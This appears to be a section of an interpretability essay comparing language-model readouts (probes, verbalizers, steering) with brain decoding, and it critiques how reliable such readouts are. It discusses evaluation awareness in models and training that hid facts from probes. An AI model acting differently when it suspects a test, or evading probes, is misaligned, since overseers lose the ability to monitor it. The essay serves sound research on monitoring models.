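Steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the direction poorly predicts how the model behaves without steering. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to compute a direction for evaluation awareness in each of six open models. At the best layer of each model, the direction separated evaluation prompts from real conversations with a score above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5.

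Yet the direction barely predicted which responses would mention an evaluation. Over 1,000 prompts, the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Steering along the direction still increased such mentions, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. The correlation was low partly because there was little variation to predict. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, and all the prompts came from one benchmark.

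It is also unclear whether an edited description needs to start from the original, because the reconstructor turns any text into a vector, including text by someone who has never seen the activation. Vitenko acknowledges not testing generic hand-written passages. Directions built from different solutions were also nearly the same, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.999, which suggests that the details of individual descriptions hardly mattered.

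The same control would be useful for the reward experiment. Researchers could write "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalized" themselves and steer with the difference between the reconstructor's vectors for the two sentences. If this worked equally well, the original result would show that the reconstructor can build effective steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer had read the activation correctly.

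A successful edit therefore shows that the rebuilt direction affects the output at the chosen token and strength. It is evidence for the edited words at most, not for the rest of the description. One of Vitenko's descriptions was right that the model had just found a contradiction, but it also included a quotation that appears nowhere in the solution. The edit replaced only the description's last paragraph, so the invented quotation stayed in both versions. The description of the couplet likewise kept its invented line about a white jacket. That line contributed to both vectors and largely cancelled when they were subtracted, so the rhyme could change from "rabbit" to "mouse" even though the line was false.

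## Where the comparison with brain decoding holds and where it fails

Interpretability researchers took the idea of a probe from neuroscience, where people had been training classifiers on brain activity for years. Neural decoding means predicting or reconstructing a stimulus, a word or a mental state from recorded brain activity. Neuroscientists have found several ways that successful decoding can mislead, and most of them also apply to language models. But neuroscientists' greatest difficulty is that recordings capture so little of what happens in a brain, which is hardly a problem with a model.

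### Decoding models and encoding models

Much of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and returns one number for each. The Brighter Side's *New AI can reconstruct what you’re looking at by reading brain activity* describes an unusually large set of recordings, the Natural Scenes Dataset. Eight volunteers each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in 30 to 40 sessions over a year. The scans had a resolution of 1.8 millimetres, and even a voxel of that size averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

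A decoding model predicts the stimulus from brain activity. The simplest kind is a linear classifier, the same tool as a probe. An encoding model predicts each voxel's response from features of the stimulus, but it can also identify what someone saw. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) cites an early example in which Kay and colleagues identified images that their model had not been trained on. They predicted the responses to 1,000 candidate images and compared the predictions with a real recording.

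A natural language autoencoder (NLA) contains both a decoding model, the verbalizer, and an encoding model, the reconstructor. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well the reconstructor works. According to Ivanova and colleagues, a decoder shows whether a feature can be predicted from the activity, even if it accounts for little of that activity, while an encoder shows how much of the activity a set of features explains. They therefore recommend encoders for comparing two theories of what a system represents, since the features each theory proposes may be equally easy to decode. They add that the comparison is unfair if one set of features is much richer. For example, a list of every letter in a sentence would predict activity better than a list of its grammatical categories, but would reveal little about the representation. A verbalizer that quotes its input raises FVE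 in a similar way.

### What brain decoders could do by 2026

Systems that reconstruct images from brain activity typically use a translator, often a linear regression, to turn the activity into an image's feature vector, and a generator to turn the features into a picture. Brain-IT, which a group at the Weizmann Institute presented in April 2026, follows this plan with a more elaborate translator. According to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, Brain-IT sorts the voxels into 128 groups by the kind of visual information they carry, then predicts the picture's content and rough layout to guide an image generator. After training on other people, it needs about an hour of scans from a new person. It still makes mistakes, such as turning a dog in a bathtub into a goat of a similar colour and a cake into three sandwiches.

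In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues published a decoder that reconstructs continuous language from brain recordings. Three participants each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, according to an expert comment for the Science Media Centre. From the resulting brain recordings, an encoding model learned to predict a person's brain responses to words. To decode a new recording, a language model proposes possible continuations, the encoding model predicts the response to each, and the decoder keeps the continuations whose predicted responses best match the recording.

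The decoder's word error rate was 0.92 to 0.94. This is the number of words that must be replaced, inserted or deleted to turn its output into the true text, divided by the number of words in the true text. Matuschak considers the measure misleading here because the decoder is designed to recover the gist. If someone hears "the dog ran off" and the decoder outputs "the puppy escaped", the error rate is 0.75 although the meaning is nearly right. However, a measure based on gist can't show whether a specific detail came from the brain or from the language model.

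The design resembles an NLA, because a text scores well if a second model can predict the activity from it. But Tang's encoding model was trained on stories the participants had heard, and it was not trained together with the language model, so the two could not develop a private code.

Tomoyasu Horikawa's "mind captioning" is closer still to a verbalizer, because it describes a state in a sentence. According to Eastern Eye's *Mind captioning*, one model converted the captions of more than 2,000 short videos into numerical signatures of their meaning, and another learned to predict these signatures from the brain activity of six volunteers who watched the videos. For a new scan, a language model revises a sentence until it fits the predicted signature. The method also worked when the volunteers recalled a video.

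Several groups have looked for brain representations that don't depend on the form in which material is presented. In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) scanned six people while they looked at pictures, read short descriptions of pictures and imagined scenes. Decoders trained on both pictures and text did at least as well as decoders trained on only one of them, and did better on captions and imagined scenes.

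The recording method strongly affects the results. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) pick up electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. D'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used data from 723 people who read or heard five million words. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, they report that words were easier to decode from MEG than from EEG, and from reading than from listening. Decoding also improved consistently with more data.

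Implanted electrodes do much better. News Ghana's *AI Systems Are Getting Closer to Decoding Human Thought* reports that a team at the University of California, Davis, turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text at about 32 words per minute with 97.5% accuracy. Words that people only imagine saying give a weaker signal. Zimmer (2025) describes a seven-word test in which a computer identified the imagined word more than 70% of the time for one participant but did little better than chance for another. The computer improved considerably after further training on imagined speech.

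### Decoding information the brain does not use

Many neuroscientists have assumed that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They use "representation" to mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A classifier can establish only that the state carries the information, not that it plays such a role.

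The usual defence of the dictum is that a linear classifier only computes a weighted sum, which a single downstream neuron could also do, so whatever the classifier finds should be available to the brain. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

Decoding accuracy can be a poor guide to which brain region is most specialized for a feature. Neuroscientists know from other methods that most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study, a classifier identified motion correctly 86% of the time from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The likely reason is a bias in how V1 as a whole responds to different directions. This bias shows up in voxels but has little to do with how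 V1 encodes motion.

A failure to decode information from a brain area is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but fMRI classifiers could not identify the face from the same areas.

Only part of this argument applies to language models. The V1 result depends on averaging many neurons into a voxel, and copying an activation involves no such averaging. A probe receives the same numbers as the model's next layer, without measurement error, but it can still find a weighted sum that the next layer never computes. For example, a probe easily found phrase boundaries in BERT, although the model did not seem to need them.

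Ritchie and colleagues suggest linking decoded information to behaviour. In one experiment, two regions of the visual cortex both carried information about an object's shape. This information could be decoded from one region only when participants answered correctly, but from the other whether or not they did, so only the first region seems likely to have guided the answers. Other studies found that people responded faster when their brain activity lay further from a classifier's decision boundary, as a standard theory of perception predicts. Ritchie and colleagues regard such results as better evidence than decoding accuracy that the brain uses the information, but not as proof, because activity in one region can correlate with what another region uses.

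A language model does the same amount of computation for each token, so it has no equivalent of a person's reaction time, but its answer probabilities could be used instead. If a state's distance from a probe's boundary predicted how confidently the model answers, the probe would have passed a stricter test than accuracy. The evaluation-awareness directions in six open models did poorly on a similar test. They separated two kinds of prompt well but barely predicted what the models wrote.

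In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf distinguishes treating brain activity as a reliable sign of a mental process from treating it as the mechanism behind that process. Classifiers are suited to finding signs. In one study, they could decode reward processing from 30% of all voxels, but that doesn't mean all of those regions process rewards. A reliable sign may be enough for a company that wants an alarm for dangerous requests, but an auditor who claims that a model refused because it suspected a test is making a claim about the mechanism.

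Ivanova and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about probes. To test whether a feature has an effect, researchers can use a probe to locate the relevant activity, but the decisive evidence comes from changing that activity. Even then, the change may not show where the processing takes place, because removing grammatical information from an early layer will harm a model that only processes it several layers later. Researchers who want to know how a model organises a feature should prefer the simplest probe that works, because the form of the probe is their hypothesis about the organisation.

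### Predicting binary numbers from decimal digits

A simulation with numbers shows that a set of features can predict the brain's response to new stimuli even if the brain doesn't encode those features. This weakens the apparent advantage of encoding models over classifiers.

The stimuli were the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. Each number's "brain activity" was its 17-digit binary form, with each digit treated like the response of one voxel. The features were the number's five decimal digits. The simulation fitted linear regressions on 90% of the numbers to predict each binary digit from the decimal digits. For each remaining number, it ranked the real patterns of all the test numbers by their similarity to the predicted pattern. On average, the correct pattern was closer to the prediction than 70% of the others were, compared with 50% for guessing.

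The simulated brain was built without decimal digits. The prediction worked because binary and decimal digits are systematically related. The leading binary digit stands for 65,536, so it is always 1 for a five-digit number that begins with 7, 8 or 9. The last binary digit is 1 for odd numbers, and odd decimal digits are slightly larger on average than even ones, which slightly improves a linear model's predictions.

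A result of 70% means a better theory is possible. If the features had been the same decimal digits under different names, the prediction would have been perfect. Neuroscientists can therefore test competing sets of features against each other and against the best score that the noise allows. Even the best-scoring set may only be related to the code the brain uses.

The same objection applies to an NLA. Its reconstructor predicts activations from English sentences, and an FVE of 0.7 shows that the two are systematically related, but not that the model's state is organised like a sentence or divided into the same concepts. The inference to shared structure is weaker than in the simulation, because the reconstructor is an entire language model and can translate between much more distant codes than a linear regression can. Activations also have no noise ceiling, so measurement error can't explain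 the unexplained 30% of the variance.

### Realistic pictures from shuffled brain data

Shirakawa and colleagues examined two systems that had produced realistic images from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Both use linear regression to predict features, including those of the viewed picture's caption, from brain activity. The caption features come from CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a common format. A text-to-image model then generates an image from the predicted features. For comparison, the researchers also tested an older method, iCNN, which predicts the internal features of an image-recognition network and searches for an image that produces them.

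They also ran all three methods on a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose test pictures come from categories absent from its training data. The older method gave recognisable results on both datasets. On Deeprecon, the two text-guided systems produced images that looked realistic but were much less related to what the person had seen. These systems produced a realistic scene even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape.

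The researchers next shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, so the data no longer contained any information about a particular picture. They then generated five images and showed the one most similar to the true picture, as one of the original studies had done. Some of the results still looked convincing.

This is possible because the pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset are less varied than they seem. Their caption features fall into about 40 clusters, each of which can be described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test pictures come from the same clusters and often have nearly the same composition. A system can therefore do well by recognising the cluster and having the generator draw a typical picture from it.

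Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers compared the CLIP features predicted for one participant with those of the correct test picture and all 8,859 training pictures. The correct picture was almost never the closest. In the second, they removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data and tried to identify which of the 40 clusters the predicted features belonged to. Accuracy was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing. It was much higher when an equally small training set included the cluster.

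The mathematics of linear regression accounts for part of the failure. If **y**ᵢ are the feature vectors of the training pictures, the prediction for any new scan is

**ŷ** = *m*₁**y**₁ + *m*₂**y**₂ + … + *m*_N **y**_N,

where the weights *m*ᵢ depend on the scan. Suppose the training vectors are all combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Then the third number of every prediction is 0, whatever the brain does. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. More examples of the same kind don't help. In their simulations, predictions for new clusters became accurate only when the training data contained enough different clusters, and the number required grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

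Good coverage can make up for a small dataset. Miyawaki and colleagues trained decoders on brain responses to only 400 random black-and-white patterns, out of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible on a 10 × 10 grid. The decoders predicted the contrast in small areas of the picture, and combining their predictions gave recognisable reconstructions of new shapes and letters.

Brain-IT also uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, and Shirakawa and colleagues extend their warning to any method tested only on those pictures. Brain-IT predicts the layout separately, which addresses one weakness of the older systems. But a goat in place of a dog is the kind of error we would expect if the recording supplied the colour, the position and "four-legged animal", and the generator supplied the rest.

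### The same mechanism in a verbalizer

A verbalizer that names the wrong Korean chronicle makes the same kind of mistake, since it gets the category right and invents the particulars.

Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why people are taken in. Let *T* be the event that a reconstruction is truthful and *R* that it looks realistic. Then

P(*T* | *R*) = P(*R* | *T*) P(*T*) / P(*R*).

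Suppose 10% of reconstructed images are truthful and all of those look realistic. If only 1% of the untruthful ones look realistic, the probability that a realistic image is truthful is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.009), or 92%. If the generator makes 95% of the untruthful ones look realistic, the probability falls to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.855), or 10%. Realism was therefore good evidence of truthfulness when untruthful images rarely looked realistic. Fluent English has never been good evidence that a verbalizer's output is truthful, because a language model writes fluently whatever vector it receives.

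Some popular tests have the same weakness in both fields. Neuroscientists often check whether a reconstruction is closer to the true picture than to another picture from the test set. If there are *k* equally common categories, and a decoder tells categories apart with probability *q* but guesses within a category, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.5/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) *q*.

A decoder that separates categories perfectly but can't distinguish one giraffe from another would have a pairwise accuracy of 75% with two categories and almost 99% with 40. In the test where whole clusters were missing from the training data, pairwise accuracy often stayed above chance even though the system failed to identify the cluster.

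Lek and colleagues had a model use NLA descriptions to choose the real continuation of a text from ten options. Their test is open to the same doubt. If the nine wrong options were random texts, a description that gave only the topic, out of about 150 equally common topics, would be enough to choose correctly 97% of the time. The model scored 97 to 99%. Chalnev's test was harder, with 1,000 activations to choose from, and topics alone could explain his 95.7% only if there were more than 10,000 topics. But he used the paired reconstructor, not an outside reader.

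Anyone who trains verbalizers could use the same controls. Shuffling each coordinate across a set of activations would show how plausible the descriptions look when the activations carry no information about any particular text. Leaving a topic out of the verbalizer's training data is less informative, because the verbalizer starts as a language model already trained on text about nearly every topic. Shirakawa and colleagues raise this problem for image generators, which were probably trained on many of the test pictures from the internet, and recommend making new pictures for testing. Li and colleagues similarly created new test material by teaching their target model invented names and words.

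In another control, they tested the image generators separately from the brain decoding by giving them a picture's true features instead of features predicted from the brain. The text-guided systems still produced images that matched the subject but not the appearance. Even a perfect reading of the brain would therefore not have led to an accurate picture, because captions leave out too much. An NLA has a similar bottleneck in its text description, but training adapts the verbalizer to it, whereas the CLIP features were fixed in advance.

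### What changes when the system is a language model

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, an essay by a researcher who works on artificial neural networks, lists reasons why these networks are easier to study than brains. Most of these reasons hold for language models, with exceptions that matter for readouts.

| | Brain decoding | Reading a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Partial, noisy and often indirect | Every number in the state |
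| Repetition | The response varies from trial to trial | The same input gives almost exactly the same state |
| Changing the state | Requires special techniques, many of them limited to animals | Requires a few lines of code |
| Reader | Must adapt to each person | Can start as a copy of the system |
| Input | Known in part | Known completely |
| Check on content | Reports and behaviour | Output that comes from the state itself |

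*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record from an artificial network without noise and return to exactly the same neurons if they need more data. They can also see every connection and its strength, which nobody can do for a human brain. But most readouts use little of this information. Researchers who read only a single activation have chosen to leave out the rest, and can go back for them.

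Repeated runs of a model on the same input can also differ slightly. In the reward experiment, tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to affect whether Claude Opus 4.6 chose an even number. Only the developer has complete access to a model's internal states, unless its weights are public, so an outside auditor who gets only the model's text has less to work with than a neuroscientist with a scanner.

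Better recording equipment has improved brain decoding. Implanted electrodes, for example, allow more accurate decoding than EEG. Recordings of a model's internal states can't be improved, so better decoding has to come from which states researchers select and how they read them. The reading method is often the limit, as when a linear probe correctly read the products that Chalnev's verbalizer got wrong.

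When a fact is hard to extract because of how a layer stores it, the problem is more like "badly formatted" information in a brain region (a phrase Ritchie and colleagues quote) than like a poor brain scan.

**Interventions.** Neuroscientists can switch neurons on and off with light (optogenetics), but this requires genetically modified cells. In a model, researchers can set any internal number to any value and rerun the rest of the computation, which made it possible to test edited descriptions by steering. This is probably the most useful difference, because researchers can test directly whether the model uses the information they decode, rather than assume it does, as the decoder's dictum would have them do. Researchers who decode stories from a person in a scanner can rarely run such a test.

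Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that Tang's decoder would work only for the person whose recordings trained it. Two brains don't have matching neurons, so using a decoder on another person requires a way to translate between them. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* trains converters to do this. Its reference model was trained on five hours of stories, and the converters transferred it to another person using brain responses to silent films.

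Copies of a model have identical weights, so researchers at different institutions can study the same neuron and use the same reader. However, a brain area such as V5/MT+ has much the same function in everyone, while layer 24 of one company's model need not correspond to layer 24 of another's.

A verbalizer copied from the target can add the target's knowledge to what it reads, and a brain decoder's language model can likewise add plausible content. *Brain-CLIPLM* extracts only a few key concepts from noisy EEG, then uses a language model to build a sentence from them. Anyone can inspect the concepts before the sentence is generated and see what the language model added, but a verbalizer provides no such intermediate list.

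Participants in Tang's study could defeat the decoder by naming animals or telling themselves another story while they listened, but a model can't keep researchers from copying its activations. Training can still make information unavailable to probes. When Dingeto trained a model to make its activations easier to reconstruct, facts that probes had been able to read from the activations disappeared.

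A neuroscientist knows which picture was on the screen, but not everything the person noticed, remembered or thought about. In a language model with fixed weights, the text so far determines the internal state, and one can in principle recover the text from that state. Image networks also keep much of their input. Shirakawa and colleagues could recover pictures with reasonable accuracy from about the 11th of 19 layers of an image-recognition network, and from the 15th with the help of a generator trained to produce natural images.

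Recovering a picture from brain activity is an achievement because the researchers hide the picture from the decoder, and a paralysed patient's words may exist nowhere else. An auditor who has a language model's transcript doesn't need to recover its text, so the more relevant comparison is with decoding recalled videos, imagined scenes and inner speech, where the content isn't in front of the person.

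Errors in brain decoding come mainly from the recording, which loses information that a generator then fills in. A language model's internal states can be recorded in full, so the errors come mainly from the generator, which fills in what it failed to read or what training did not reward it for reporting. A better scanner would help with brain decoding, but researchers studying language models need ways to tell the target model's computation from the generator's own.

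### What people and models can report

Neuroscientists can ask participants what they perceived, which matters most when it differs from what was presented. For example, *Isolating Neural Signatures of Conscious Speech Perception* reports an experiment with sine-wave speech, an artificial sound that people can hear either as noise or as words. Identical sounds produced an additional brain response after 200 to 300 milliseconds when people heard them as speech. Decoding the stimulus could not have explained this difference, since the stimulus was the same.

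Even in people, reports have limits, because reporting involves brain activity that researchers can mistake for a sign of awareness. *Isolating Neural Signatures of Conscious Speech Perception* therefore compared sounds that mattered for the participants' task with sounds that didn't. The P3b, a brain signal often linked to awareness, did not differ significantly between speech and noise when the sounds were irrelevant to the task.

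A language model can also answer questions about itself, and its answers show which content can reach the output. Researchers can change the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes accordingly, as in the J-lens experiment with sports. This is a stricter check than anyone can make of a person's report, because researchers can repeat it from the same starting point as often as they like.

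A model's report on its internal states comes from the same weights as those states, so it isn't independent evidence about them. Training on human writing has also taught the model what a sensible explanation sounds like. It could give one after reading its own transcript, without any access to the states that produced its earlier answer. When Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation only after someone asked, the question may have prompted the judgement.

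People often can't explain their own choices either. But a participant who has just been told to picture a kite can usually say whether they did, and researchers have good reasons to believe the answer. They have no comparable reason to trust a model's report of what it was representing unless an intervention or a planted fact supports it. Planting a fact partly helps, because researchers then know what the model learned, but they still don't know which of its states use the fact. They are therefore less certain about what a particular activation represents than about whether a cooperative participant pictured a kite.

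### Whether this is "reading thoughts"

The term "mind reading" is contested even for brain decoding. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel*, the Weizmann Institute described Brain-IT as a "mind-reading" model. Michal Irani, who leads the group that built it, told Live Science, "We're not reading people's thoughts." The system recovers pictures that people are looking at, with their full cooperation, and can't reproduce memories or imagined scenes. Eastern Eye reports that Alexander Huth, who worked on Tang's decoder, said nobody had yet shown that reading private thoughts was possible.

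The phrase can reasonably be used about language models. Anthropic called its 2025 account of the Dallas experiment *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, and the Texas representation has features that people associate with thoughts. It appears in neither the question nor the answer, the model derives it from what it has read, and replacing it changes the conclusion. Brain-IT recovers something much less private, the images that people were shown. If a thought is an internal state that carries information and affects later processing because of that information, the Texas representation is a thought.

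Some objections to the phrase "reading thoughts" don't depend on whether the model is conscious. "Reading" implies that the text was already there and that the reader got it right. But an activation contains no sentence, and the decimal-digit simulation shows that a good translation into some format isn't evidence that the original used that format. Many claims in a verbalizer's text have no support in the input. Much of the rest describes the input, which is closer to recovering the picture a person is viewing than to discovering a private thought. "Thoughts" suggests a subject who has them and could confirm them, and no experiment with readouts has tested whether there is one.

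The description is justified for the Dallas result because an intervention on a particular representation supports it. A paragraph from a verbalizer has usually had no such test, so "a guess about the model's state" is more accurate and also reminds people to check.
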